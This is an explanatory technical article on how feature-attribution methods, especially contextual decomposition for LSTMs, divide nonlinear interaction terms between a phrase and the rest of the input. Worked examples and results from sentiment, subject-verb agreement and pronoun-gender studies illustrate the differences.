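# How attribution methods divide nonlinear interaction terms between a feature group and the rest of the input

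## Why a nonlinear function leaves a term to be shared

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input with many parts, called input features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a film review. It computes a number from them, such as a score for how positive the review is. An attribution method gives each feature a positive or negative number for its contribution to that output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) list some practical uses in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*: a doctor can see which part of an image led to an imaging model's diagnosis, and a developer can use the scores to debug a network.

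Attribution questions often concern several features at once, such as a phrase in a review or a patch of an image. These features form the feature group, and all the others form its complement. The group and its complement each get one score.

A feature's contribution has to be measured against something. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A network usually can't run with a feature missing, since every input slot needs some value, so attribution methods put in a stand-in, called the baseline. For image models the baseline is often a black image, and for text models a vector of zeros in place of a word's usual vector. There are other ways to simulate absence. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods partly by how they do it. Some substitute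 a neutral value, some average over many possible values, and some train a separate model for each subset of features.

An attribution is complete if its scores sum to the model's output at the actual input minus its output at the baseline. Several research traditions arrived at completeness separately, so it has several other names, including efficiency, conservation, local accuracy and summation-to-delta. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes it as the closest the field has to a universal target. Completeness matters most when someone uses the output as a quantity. For example, if a model sets an insurance premium, the customer may reasonably expect the itemised reasons to add up to the price.

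### Linear layers split cleanly

In a linear model, the standard attribution for each feature is its weight times its distance from the baseline. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) starts from this rule. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecast that multiplies one investment by 1.05 and another by 10. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the forecast is $115,000, of which $105,000 is attributed to the first investment and $10,000 to the second. All five attribution methods compared in the paper give this result.

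A neural network consists of many small units, and each unit begins with a linear step of the same kind. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and adds a constant called the bias, b. Take a baseline of zero. Let β be the sum of the weighted inputs from the group and γ the sum of those from the complement. The unit's summed input is then

β + γ + b.

Changing the complement's features changes γ and leaves β alone, so nobody has to decide anything. The bias belongs to neither side, and it drops out when one subtracts the baseline value. (If the baseline is not zero, everything below still holds, provided that β and γ stand for weighted differences from the baseline and b for the unit's summed input at the baseline.)

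If networks had only linear steps, attribution would be finished here, because a stack of linear layers is itself linear. But each unit passes its sum through a nonlinear activation function, σ. The most common one in the examples below is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two others are tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid, which maps it into the range from 0 to 1. With ReLU, the bias often works as a threshold. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced the DeepLIFT method, shows a unit with a bias of −10 whose output stays at zero until the input passes 10.

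### What the nonlinearity leaves over

The unit's output, σ(β + γ + b), cannot be written as a term that depends only on β plus a term that depends only on γ when σ is ReLU, as Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) note in *How does this interaction affect me?* For any continuous σ, such a split is possible for all values of β and γ only if σ is a straight line.

What one can do is measure how far the output falls from such a sum. Start from the baseline, where both parts are absent and the output is σ(b). Bring in one part at a time:

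- The group's solo effect is σ(β + b) − σ(b).
- The complement's solo effect is σ(γ + b) − σ(b).

Then bring in both. The total change is σ(β + γ + b) − σ(b), and subtracting the two solo effects from it leaves the interaction term:

I = σ(β + γ + b) − σ(β + b) − σ(γ + b) + σ(b).

The last term is easy to forget because it is zero for a ReLU unit whose bias is zero or negative. For a sigmoid unit with no bias, it is 0.5, which the unit outputs even when no input is present.

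This four-term difference is a standard measure of interaction. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) uses it for pairs of features in a whole model. The paper explains that the difference is zero when two features do not interact, because adding the second feature then has the same effect whether or not the first is present. Tsang and colleagues interpret the difference geometrically, by plotting the four outputs above the corners of a rectangle with one side for each part. A flat plane passes through all four points exactly when I is zero, and the size of I measures how far the points are from lying on one plane.

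The same picture shows when a unit produces an interaction and which sign it has. For a smooth σ, I is the double integral of σ's second derivative over that rectangle, so it comes from the bends in the function. ReLU has a single bend, at zero. If the four sums b, β + b, γ + b and β + γ + b all lie on the same side of zero, the unit is linear over the whole range and I = 0. There is an interaction to share only when zero falls strictly between the smallest and largest sums. Because ReLU bends upward, I is then positive if β and γ have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs.

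### Three examples

Three small cases, all with a single ReLU unit, cover most of what can happen. In each the baseline output is zero.

| Example | β | γ | b | Group's solo effect | Complement's solo effect | Output | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 3 | −4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Example A shows partial cancellation. The group alone produces an output of 3, and the complement alone produces 0 because ReLU turns −2 into zero. Together they produce 1. The complement lowers the group's output by 2 but has no effect alone, so its entire influence is in the interaction term, 1 − 3 − 0 = −2.

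In B, the complement outweighs the group, so the sum is −1 and the unit outputs zero, as it would with no input. The scores of a complete attribution must therefore sum to zero, but they could both be zero or they could be 3 and −3.

In Example C, the sum exceeds ReLU's threshold of 0 only when the group and the complement are both present. The group alone brings the sum to −2 and the complement alone brings it to exactly 0, and ReLU outputs 0 in both cases. Both solo effects are therefore zero, and the entire output is interaction.

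Example B could describe how a praise-detecting unit in a sentiment model processes the phrase "not good". The word "good", which is the group, adds 3 to the unit's sum, and "not", which is the complement, subtracts 4. "Good" could get a score of 3, because it is a positive word that another word has cancelled, or 0, because it produces no praise in this sentence. Both scores are defensible, and the unit's arithmetic is the same in either case.

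Now imagine a second unit that responds to the negation itself and switches on only when both words are present, as in example C. The weights here are invented, but trained networks do contain units that respond to negation. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) gave a sentiment network the sentence "this is not good" and identified the filters (units that scan the text for a pattern) that mattered most for the words "not good". On about 4,000 sentences from a standard collection of film reviews, some of these filters responded largely to negation, with a few stray errors. Dhamdhere and colleagues go further and argue that negation ought to show up as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and that a sentiment network without such an interaction needs fixing. On that view, the interaction term is often what the model had to learn.

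### Removing one part at a time

The most direct way to score a feature is to remove it and measure how the output changes, a method called removal, occlusion or leave-one-out. The simplest version, which Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1, sets a single feature to zero, runs the network again and subtracts the new output from the old. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did this with the words of film reviews in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), and found that some words had negative scores, meaning the model's decision improved without them.

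Researchers also apply removal inside a network, to intermediate quantities the model computes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic language model, in which researchers set one learned internal feature at a time to zero. This measures the feature's full effect, including the nonlinear parts, but requires one run of the model per feature. The researchers therefore often used a linear approximation, which takes less computation, to decide which features to remove. The two measures had a correlation of 0.8 in their case studies, which is close but still allows them to differ considerably for individual features.

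Removal fails completeness even in example A. Removing the group lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the group's score is 1. Removing the complement raises the output from 1 to 3, so the complement's score is −2. The scores sum to −1, while the output is 1.

The algebra shows where the error comes from. The group's removal score is

σ(β + γ + b) − σ(γ + b) = (the group's solo effect) + I,

and the complement's is its own solo effect plus I. Each removal wipes out the whole interaction, so the sum counts I twice. In A this puts the total off by −2. In B the scores are 0 and −3, where the total should be 0. In C they are 1 and 1, where it should be 1.

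A term shared by more features is counted more times. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) use a toy scene classifier whose "study room" score is 3 if there is a book, plus another 2 if a book, a desk and a lamp are all present. With all three present, the score is 5. If each object is credited with the drop in score when it alone is removed, the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each. These credits add up to 9 because each includes the full 2 points for the combination.

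When features are redundant, the error goes the other way. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output reaches its maximum when either of two inputs is on. With both on, the output is 1 above its baseline value, but removing either input changes nothing, so both leave-one-out scores are zero and account for none of the increase. Each solo effect is 1, and I = −1. Features also overlap in *ModelLens*, a system for finding a suitable machine-learning model for a given task, which uses each candidate model's name and written description as features. The *ModelLens* paper (2026) reports that each helps considerably on its own and adds much less when the other is present, an overlap that leave-one-out scores obscure.

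Solo effects alone are no better for this purpose, since they sum to 3 in A and to 0 in C. The scores that Tsang and colleagues propose are solo effects. They place a group of words in an otherwise blank context and measure the change from the baseline. These scores add up only because all features that interact are first merged into one set. "Not good" would then get a single score, with no separate score for what "good" contributed to it.

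Unless the interaction term I is 0, two scores cannot satisfy all three equations one might want: the group's score equals the effect of removing the group, the complement's score equals the effect of removing the complement, and the two scores sum to the effect of removing both. Ancona and colleagues extend this requirement to sets of any size n and call it Sensitivity-n. They prove that Occlusion-1 and the four gradient-based methods they study satisfy it for every n only when the model behaves linearly.

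Removing a feature still correctly shows what the output would be without it, but the effects measured this way for different features aren't shares of a whole.

### Every way of sharing it is complete

To get shares of a whole, one has to divide the interaction term. Let the group receive its solo effect plus a fraction λ of I, and the complement its own solo effect plus the rest:

- group: σ(β + b) − σ(b) + λI
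- complement: σ(γ + b) − σ(b) + (1 − λ)I

The two scores sum to σ(β + γ + b) − σ(b) whatever λ is, so every member of this family is complete. In example A the group gets 3 − 2λ and the complement gets −2 + 2λ. With λ = 0 the scores are 3 and −2, with λ = ½ they are 2 and −1, and with λ = 1 they are 1 and 0. All three pairs sum to 1. (Removal's mistake, in these terms, is to use λ = 1 for the group and λ = 0 for the complement at the same time.)

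For "not good" in the praise unit, λ = 0 gives "good" a score of 3 and "not" a score of −3, while λ = 1 gives both words a score of zero. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude from the first pair that the words had strong opposing effects, and from the second that neither word mattered.

The λ family is closely related to a set of divisions in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how partners should divide what they earn together. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes this set, called the Harsanyi set. It contains every division that shares each combination's surplus among the partners in that combination, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A combination's surplus is what it earns beyond what its smaller combinations already account for. The shares in every such division add up to the total. With two partners, the joint surplus is I, and the Harsanyi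 set is the λ family with λ between 0 and 1.

A rule can fix λ at ½ for every unit and every input, or let it vary with β and γ. For example, setting λ = |β| / (|β| + |γ|) gives 3/5 in example A and 1/4 in example C. The share can also depend on the form of the function. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) considers x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, a product that is zero unless both inputs are present. An equal split gives each input half of the output. Integrated gradients, a method that follows the output as all inputs grow together from the baseline, gives x₁ 100/101 of it. The paper regards the second split as much more equitable because x₁ enters the product a hundred times. This argument relies on how the function works, since both splits satisfy completeness.

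Completeness excludes very little here, because if the interaction term I is not zero, any two numbers that sum to the total correspond to exactly one value of λ. Contextual decomposition, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, Shapley values and integrated gradients differ largely in how they arrive at λ. The size of I also depends on how one defines absence.

### Products show the shared terms openly

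Activation functions are not the only source of interactions. Some networks also multiply one computed value by another. A well-known case is the LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence word by word and uses such gate products to control what it keeps in memory. If each factor has a part from the group and a part from the complement, the product expands into four terms:

(β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) = β₁β₂ + γ₁γ₂ + β₁γ₂ + γ₁β₂.

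The first term is the group's solo effect and the second is the complement's. Each of the two cross terms multiplies a contribution from the group by one from the complement, and their sum is I. If the factors also have biases b₁ and b₂, the product has nine terms. The term b₁b₂ is the baseline output, and a term such as β₁b₂, which multiplies a contribution from the group by a bias, counts towards the group's solo effect. The interaction is still β₁γ₂ + γ₁β₂.

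A rule can treat two separate cross terms differently. Suppose β₁ = 2, γ₁ = 1, β₂ = 3 and γ₂ = −1. The product is 3 × 2 = 6. The solo effects are 6 and −1, and the cross terms are −2 and 3, so I = 1. A rule that assigns each cross term to the side that supplied its first factor gives −2 to the group and 3 to the complement. The scores are then 4 and 2, which sum to 6. The group's score is 2 below its solo effect, while I is +1, so λ = −2. A value of λ outside the range from 0 to 1 is not necessarily an error, because an ordinary rule can produce one when the cross terms partly cancel.

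Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, base their method for LSTMs on this expansion and interpret the cross terms as interactions between the phrase and the rest of the sentence. In an LSTM, however, the factors of a gate product are mostly outputs of a sigmoid or a tanh. One has to split these outputs into parts before expanding the product, and each output already has its own interaction term.

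## Contextual decomposition in LSTMs

Contextual decomposition, a method by Murdoch and colleagues, gives one score to a phrase and another to the rest of the sentence. It splits the interaction term equally between the two at each activation function, but for most gate products it assigns the whole term to the rest of the sentence. The only justification for several of its smaller design choices is that they gave better results.

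### What an LSTM computes

From each word to the next, an LSTM carries two lists of numbers: a cell state c, which works as its memory, and a hidden state h, which feeds the next step and, after the last word, the output. At step t the network combines the new word's vector, xₜ, with the previous hidden state, hₜ₋₁, to compute three gates and a candidate for storage:

- forget gate fₜ, input gate iₜ and output gate oₜ: sigmoid(Wxₜ + Vhₜ₋₁ + b)
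- candidate gₜ: tanh(Wxₜ + Vhₜ₋₁ + b)

Each of the four has its own learned weights, W and V, and its own bias, b. The network then updates its two states, multiplying element by element:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate controls how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate controls how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate controls how much of the memory reaches the hidden state.

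Contextual decomposition repeats the trained network's computation without changing the network, keeping each state as a sum of two parts, hₜ = βₜ + γₜ and cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ. All parts start at zero. The β parts are meant to hold what a chosen phrase contributes by itself, and the γ parts hold everything that involves other words. A linear layer turns the last hidden state into a score for each class, such as "positive", so the final β and γ can pass through it separately. The output from β is the phrase's score. Every phrase needs its own pass, so scoring each word of a 20-word review separately takes 20 passes.

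### Averaging over orderings at an activation function

The summed input of a gate has up to four terms: one from the new word, one from the phrase's part of the previous hidden state, one from the complement's part, and the bias. Murdoch and colleagues add these terms one at a time and measure the change each causes in the gate's output. The terms have no natural order, so the method credits each with its average change over all possible orderings (at most 24). This average is the Shapley value from game theory, applied to a single activation function.

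With only β and γ there are two orderings. If the group comes first, it moves the output from σ(0) to σ(β). If it comes second, it moves the output from σ(γ) to σ(β + γ). The group's score is the average of the two changes:

½[σ(β) − σ(0)] + ½[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)].

The first bracket is the group's solo effect. The second is its removal score, which equals the solo effect plus I. Their average is the solo effect plus ½I, so λ = ½. If a bias always comes first in the ordering, the starting point shifts from σ(0) to σ(b), but λ is still ½.

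LSTMs don't use ReLU at these points, but the formula works for any activation function. Applied to the three ReLU examples, with the bias first, it gives:

| Example | Group's change if first | Group's change if second | Group's score | Complement's score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In each row the scores sum exactly to the output, and this holds for any number of terms. Within one ordering, each change starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel and the changes sum to σ(all terms) − σ(0). Averaging over orderings doesn't change that sum. σ(0) is 0 for tanh but 0.5 for a sigmoid, so with a sigmoid some term must include the 0.5 for the parts to sum to the gate's value. The bias is the natural choice, since it is present even without any input.

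*LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020) reports that the two parts together differed from the network's output scores by less than 0.001% on average. That error is small enough to come from rounding, which suggests that the decomposition is exact, although the paper describes it as necessarily approximate because sigmoid and tanh are nonlinear.

The two-term formula in the paper's appendix subtracts σ(y₁) where it should subtract σ(y₂), almost certainly a misprint. As printed, the formula gives each term half of the total change, whatever the terms' sizes. The scores in Example A would both be 0.5 and would still sum to 1, so scores can add up exactly to the total change even when they ignore the sizes of the terms.

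Saphra and Lopez's second concern is valid, because changing the other words can change the part assigned to the phrase. Murdoch and colleagues describe β as the contribution of the phrase alone, but one of the two averaged terms measures what the phrase adds when the other words are already present. For a ReLU with no bias, a phrase with β = 3 scores 3 if γ = 0, 2 if γ = −2, and 1.5 if γ = −4.

The score also depends on how many terms the group is split into. In the original method, a phrase's newest word and its earlier words enter a gate as separate terms. Suppose the 3 in example A consists of a 1 and a 2. The three terms then have six orderings, and their average contributions are 5/6 for the 1, 8/6 for the 2, and −7/6 for the complement. The group's total rises from 2 to about 2.17 and the complement's falls from −1 to about −1.17, although the unit receives the same inputs and produces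 the same output.

### The opposite choice at gate products

After writing each gate as a sum of parts, contextual decomposition multiplies out the gate products and assigns each resulting term to either the phrase or its complement. A term goes to the phrase if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other is a bias. All other terms go to the complement, including every cross term between the phrase and the complement, so λ = 0.

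As an example, take a memory cell that holds the value 2, to which the phrase contributed 3 and the complement −1. The forget gate is at 0.6, with 0.4 from the phrase and 0.2 from the complement. (The example leaves out the bias.) The cell keeps 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which expands into four terms:

- phrase's gate part × phrase's memory: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2
- complement's gate part × complement's memory: 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2
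- phrase's gate part × complement's memory: 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4
- complement's gate part × phrase's memory: 0.2 × 3 = 0.6

The phrase gets the first term, 1.2. The complement gets the other three, which sum to 0. So far the decomposition is complete.

Scoring every part of a sentence requires running the method again with the complement as the phrase. The complement's score is then only its solo effect, −0.2. The two phrase scores, 1.2 and −0.2, sum to 1.0, but the cell's value is 1.2. The missing 0.2 is the interaction term, −0.4 + 0.6, which each run assigns to the side that is not the phrase. Activation functions leave no such gap. In example A, the two sides score 2 and −1 regardless of which one is the phrase.

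Another possible rule for the product gives each side half of the cross terms, which makes the scores 1.3 and −0.1. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a method for a recent type of image network, uses this symmetric rule for products of two factors.

### Biases and the output gate

Multiplying the input gate by the candidate also produces a term that is the product of their two biases. Murdoch and colleagues assign this term to the complement, which fits their definition of β because the term involves no word of the phrase.

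They also restrict the averaging to orderings in which the bias comes first. The only reason they give is that this improved the results. Another possible defense is that a bias that comes first becomes part of the baseline, so the group and complement share only the change from there. The choice has a large effect on the attributions. In example C, with β = 1, γ = 3 and b = −3, putting the bias first gives 0.5 each to the group and the complement and nothing to the bias. Averaging over all six orderings gives 5/6 to the group, 11/6 to the complement and −10/6 to the bias.

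The treatment of the output gate is the other choice justified only by empirical results. The method splits tanh(cₜ) into two parts but multiplies both by the whole gate, because splitting the gate as well did not improve the results. If the gate in the example above were an output gate, the phrase would get 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the complement 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6. The phrase's share would include the cross term between its own value and the other words' contribution to the gate. At the forget gate, the complement receives this kind of term.

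### Evidence from sentiment models

LSTMs were a standard choice for processing text in 2018. Murdoch and colleagues tested their method on two LSTMs that classified reviews as positive or negative. One was 87.2% accurate on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which also has sentiment labels for the phrases within each review. The other misclassified 4.6% of reviews from Yelp, a site for rating businesses.

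The first test compared the scores of single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simpler model that gives every word a fixed weight. The reasoning was that people generally trust these coefficients as explanations if the regression predicts well, so a good score for a word in the LSTM should be related to its coefficient. The second test used SST reviews in which a phrase one-third to two-thirds as long as the review had the opposite sentiment to the whole. One review praises an actress in its first half and complains about her choices in its second. A good method should give each phrase a score that matches the phrase's own sentiment. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation, measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones.

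| Method | Correlation with coefficients, SST | Correlation with coefficients, Yelp | Separation of dissenting phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition (an earlier method for LSTMs) | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

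Contextual decomposition ranked first on SST in both tests and second on Yelp. Its correlation lead over integrated gradients is small, and integrated gradients was hard to set up for the comparison. The researchers consulted its creators, used a row of full stops as the baseline, rescaled the scores for each review, and dropped about 6% of the Yelp reviews because of numerical problems.

Contextual decomposition's lead was larger for dissenting phrases, where integrated gradients scored 87% of the positive ones as negative. A search of short Yelp phrases gave similar results. In "used to be my favorite", which is negative as a whole, the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative, while contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

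Whether that is the right answer depends on the question, just as "good" in example B could get either 3 or 0. Both tests favor scores like the 3 because they compare a phrase's score with a judgement of the phrase by itself, and a rule that excludes cross terms from the phrase's score will tend to produce such scores. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) makes a related objection to using a logistic regression on single words as the standard of comparison, because it ignores word order and context, which the LSTM can use.

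That paper also tested contextual decomposition on tasks with known answers, using 50 tiny LSTMs trained to add two numbers that appeared somewhere in a sequence and another 50 trained to subtract one number from the other. Each LSTM had a single hidden unit. For addition, the scores from contextual decomposition correlated almost perfectly with the two numbers. For subtraction, the correlations should have been 1 and −1, but they averaged −0.26 and −0.50, and only about half of the total credit went to the two numbers. Subtraction depends on which number came first, and the network uses its gates to keep track of this. The paper suggests that the split becomes inaccurate when gates saturate, meaning that their values are so close to 0 or 1 that more input hardly changes them. The parts of the split always sum exactly to the total, so any such inaccuracy must be in how the credit is divided.

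Contextual decomposition did much better on real film reviews. The researchers deleted up to three words from each sentence, starting with those a method scored highest, and measured the loss of accuracy. On a scale where random deletion is 0 and the best removal-based ranking is 100, contextual decomposition scored 92. So it can find the words that matter to a sentiment model and still give wrong values for contributions that pass through gates.

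### Using the missing cross terms

Separate phrase scores leave out the cross terms, so subtracting them from the score of the combined phrase recovers the interaction. Murdoch and colleagues did this with negation. They searched the SST training data for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", scored each whole phrase, and subtracted the separate scores of the negation word and of the words it negates. The remainder was clearly positive when the negation made a phrase positive, clearly negative when it made a phrase negative, and in both cases large compared with other interactions in short phrases. Leave-one-out was the only alternative that could produce such a remainder, and its scores for the two kinds of negation overlapped around zero.

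The remainder is also a full vector before the last layer turns it into a score, so one can search for other interactions with similar vectors. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". This is fairly good evidence that the network had learned something general about negation. The search is possible only because the product rule keeps cross terms out of the individual scores. A symmetric rule would have split them between the two parts, leaving much less in the remainder.

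Saphra and Lopez use the same remainder to measure the interdependence of two words. They decompose an LSTM's hidden state for the two words together and for each word separately, subtract the two separate parts from the joint part, and divide the size of the result by the size of the joint part. In English sentences, interdependence was lower for words further apart in the grammatical structure, even among pairs with the same number of words between them. Saphra and Lopez report values for pairs of words several positions apart, although Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) state in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* that interaction methods based on contextual decomposition only allow contiguous groups of words to interact.

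They also used the measure to study how an LSTM learns rules such as "either" being followed later by "or". They trained networks on random symbols in which one special symbol was always followed by another a fixed number of steps later. When the symbols in between formed sequences that also appeared elsewhere in the training data, the network learned the rule sooner but failed to predict the second symbol after unfamiliar sequences. The interdependence between the first symbol and the sequence after it was also much higher in these networks. They had apparently built the long-range rule on top of short sequences they had already learned.

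### Fifteen terms to assign

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) introduced Generalised Contextual Decomposition (GCD), which lets researchers vary the rule for assigning products. GCD first adds the new word to the phrase or to the words outside it, so each gate has three parts: phrase, outside words and bias. Multiplying the forget gate's three parts by the old memory's two parts gives six terms, and multiplying the input gate's three parts by the candidate's three parts gives nine. The researcher then chooses which of these 15 terms count towards the phrase.

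The paper compares three sets with the original choice. IN is meant to capture the phrase's contribution. INTERCEPT* captures what the network does because of its biases, which the paper calls intercepts. ¬INTERCEPT captures what the phrase contributes without the biases. In the table, the source is the value that a gate multiplies.

| Gate part × source part | Number of terms | Original | IN | INTERCEPT* | ¬INTERCEPT |
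|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase × phrase | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bias × phrase | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Phrase × bias | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Outside × phrase | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bias × bias | 1 | no | only at the phrase's own words | yes | no |
| Phrase × outside | 2 | no | no | no | no |
| Bias × outside | 2 | no | no | no | no |
| Outside × bias | 1 | no | no | no | no |
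| Outside × outside | 2 | no | no | no | no |

For INTERCEPT*, all words of the sentence count as outside the phrase, and the "phrase" part consists of the network's initial state and what the biases add. The condition on the bias × bias term in IN comes from a later version of contextual decomposition for other kinds of network. That version also replaced the averaging for ReLU units.

The main change from the original is the "outside × phrase" row. In "The keys on the table are", the verb's form depends on "keys", but the network must hold that information back until the verb is due, and the words in between control when it is released. Under the original rule, the phrase loses credit for its information whenever another word's gate contribution lets that information through. Jumelet and colleagues took their alternative from *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment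 Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017), which gives the source all the credit for a product and the gate none. The argument is that the gate has already had its effect, because its value determines how much of the source reaches the rest of the network.

In the forget-gate example, this rule gives the phrase 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 and the complement −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6. If the complement is scored as the phrase, it gets −0.6 again, so the two scores now sum to the 1.2 that the cell keeps. The drawback is that a word can get no credit for its effect on other words through a gate. If a network handled "not good" by using "not" to close a gate on "good", "not" would get no credit, so the rule is less suited to negation than to agreement between a verb and a distant noun.

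### Singular by default

Jumelet and colleagues applied GCD to a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. They gave it sentences such as "The boys near the car greet" and checked whether it preferred the verb form that agrees with the subject. A noun between the subject and the verb, like "car", is called an attractor because it may draw the network towards the wrong form. They then repeated the test, keeping only a chosen set of terms. For the sets IN and ¬INTERCEPT, the phrase was the subject.

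The table below gives the percentage of correct verb forms. The last column, from the paper's appendix, repeats ¬INTERCEPT with the bias always first in the orderings, as in the original method. The other GCD columns use the full set of orderings.

| Subject and intervening words | Whole network | IN | INTERCEPT* | ¬INTERCEPT | ¬INTERCEPT, bias first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, none | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 | 7.7 |
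| Plural, none | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 | 65.7 |
| Singular, singular attractor | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Singular, plural attractor | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 | 14.3 |
| Plural, singular attractor | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 82.7 |
| Plural, plural attractor | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 | 81.0 |
| Singular, a name | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 76.2 | 12.4 |
| Plural, a name | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 | 82.0 |

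With only the subject's contribution, the network got nearly all plural verbs right, and often did better than with the whole sentence. Accuracy mostly fell for singular subjects, which suggests that some of the evidence for a singular verb came from elsewhere in the sentence. With only the biases' contribution, the network chose the singular form almost every time, whether or not it was correct. The paper concludes that the network uses default reasoning, predicting a singular verb unless it finds evidence for a plural. In the training text, the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common as the singular ones, so the default does not simply reflect how often each form appeared.

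The last two columns show how much such numbers depend on the allocation rule. Without the bias terms, the network chose the correct verb for singular subjects in 60.5% to 76.2% of cases under one treatment of the bias, and in 7.7% to 14.8% under the other. With a saturating function such as tanh, the first term usually gets the largest share. If the bias always comes first, the words therefore get a smaller share, and removing the bias removes more of the prediction. According to a footnote, the researchers discovered this effect only after peer review. They switched to all orderings to treat the bias like the other terms, and published both sets of results.

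They report that the switch did not change their conclusions qualitatively, and in both versions the singular cases do depend more on the biases. But the paper's claim that the network without bias terms has a strong preference for plural verbs describes the bias-first numbers better than the main ones. Some of the remaining preference comes from a separate bias in the output layer, which on average favours plural verbs. Without that output bias, the main ¬INTERCEPT accuracy for singular subjects rises to between 83.5% and 90.9%.

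### "He" by default

The second experiment used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", which can correctly continue with either "he" or "she". The researchers therefore asked which pronoun each noun supported. They built 500 sentences for each combination of male and female subject and object, once with clearly gendered words and once with stereotyped job titles such as "doctor" and "nurse".

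With clearly gendered words, the network linked pronouns to the right people, favoring "he" in all sentences with two men and in only 1.2% of sentences with two women. The biases alone favored "he" in every sentence of every kind. They still did so in at least 92.2% of cases after the researchers removed the output layer's bias, so the LSTM's internal biases also have a male default.

The output layer adds a second constant, a bias of 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". This bias can dominate a score that contains only part of the evidence. In sentences with two women, the subject's contribution alone favoured "he" 77.2% of the time with the output bias included and 0.8% without it. A reader who saw only the first figure would think that the network had not used the subject's gender.

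Stereotyped job titles gave a different result. Even when both people had stereotypically female jobs, the whole network preferred "he" in 84.6% of sentences, and the subject's contribution, without the output bias, favoured "he" in 75.6%. The network followed the gender stereotype only for stereotypically male jobs. In this case the default does match the training text, where "he" was nearly four times as common as "she".

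For sentences with two women and clear gender, putting the bias first also reduced the share of cases in which the subject favoured "he" from 77.2% to 50.0%. The biases still favoured "he" in 100% of cases.

### Other evidence about the default

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) reached a seemingly different conclusion about number agreement. They traced how the subject's number affects the verb along every route through the gates of a two-layer LSTM. Most of the effect ran along a single route, whatever words came between the subject and the verb. An attractor exerted an opposing influence along its own equivalent route, without weakening the subject's influence. They take this as a sign that the network had learned a general rule and was not relying on statistical shortcuts.

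The two findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Lu and colleagues started from a neutral version of the subject, halfway between its singular and plural word vectors, and measured what changes as the word becomes singular or plural. A preference stored in the biases is already present at that starting point, so their method doesn't measure it. GCD keeps the biases as separate terms and can show such a preference. A network could well have both a singular default and a reliable route for overriding it.

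In a follow-up study, *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) applied GCD to English and Dutch networks, some of which combined an LSTM with attention, a mechanism that lets a network access earlier positions directly. They checked whether the subject's score was higher for the verb form that agrees with it than for the other form. In the English attention network, it was higher in at least 89% of cases for singular subjects but in at most 16% for plural ones. The same network chose plural verbs about as accurately as singular ones, which does not fit the extreme singular default that the scores seem to show. Kersten and colleagues leave the cause of this mismatch open.

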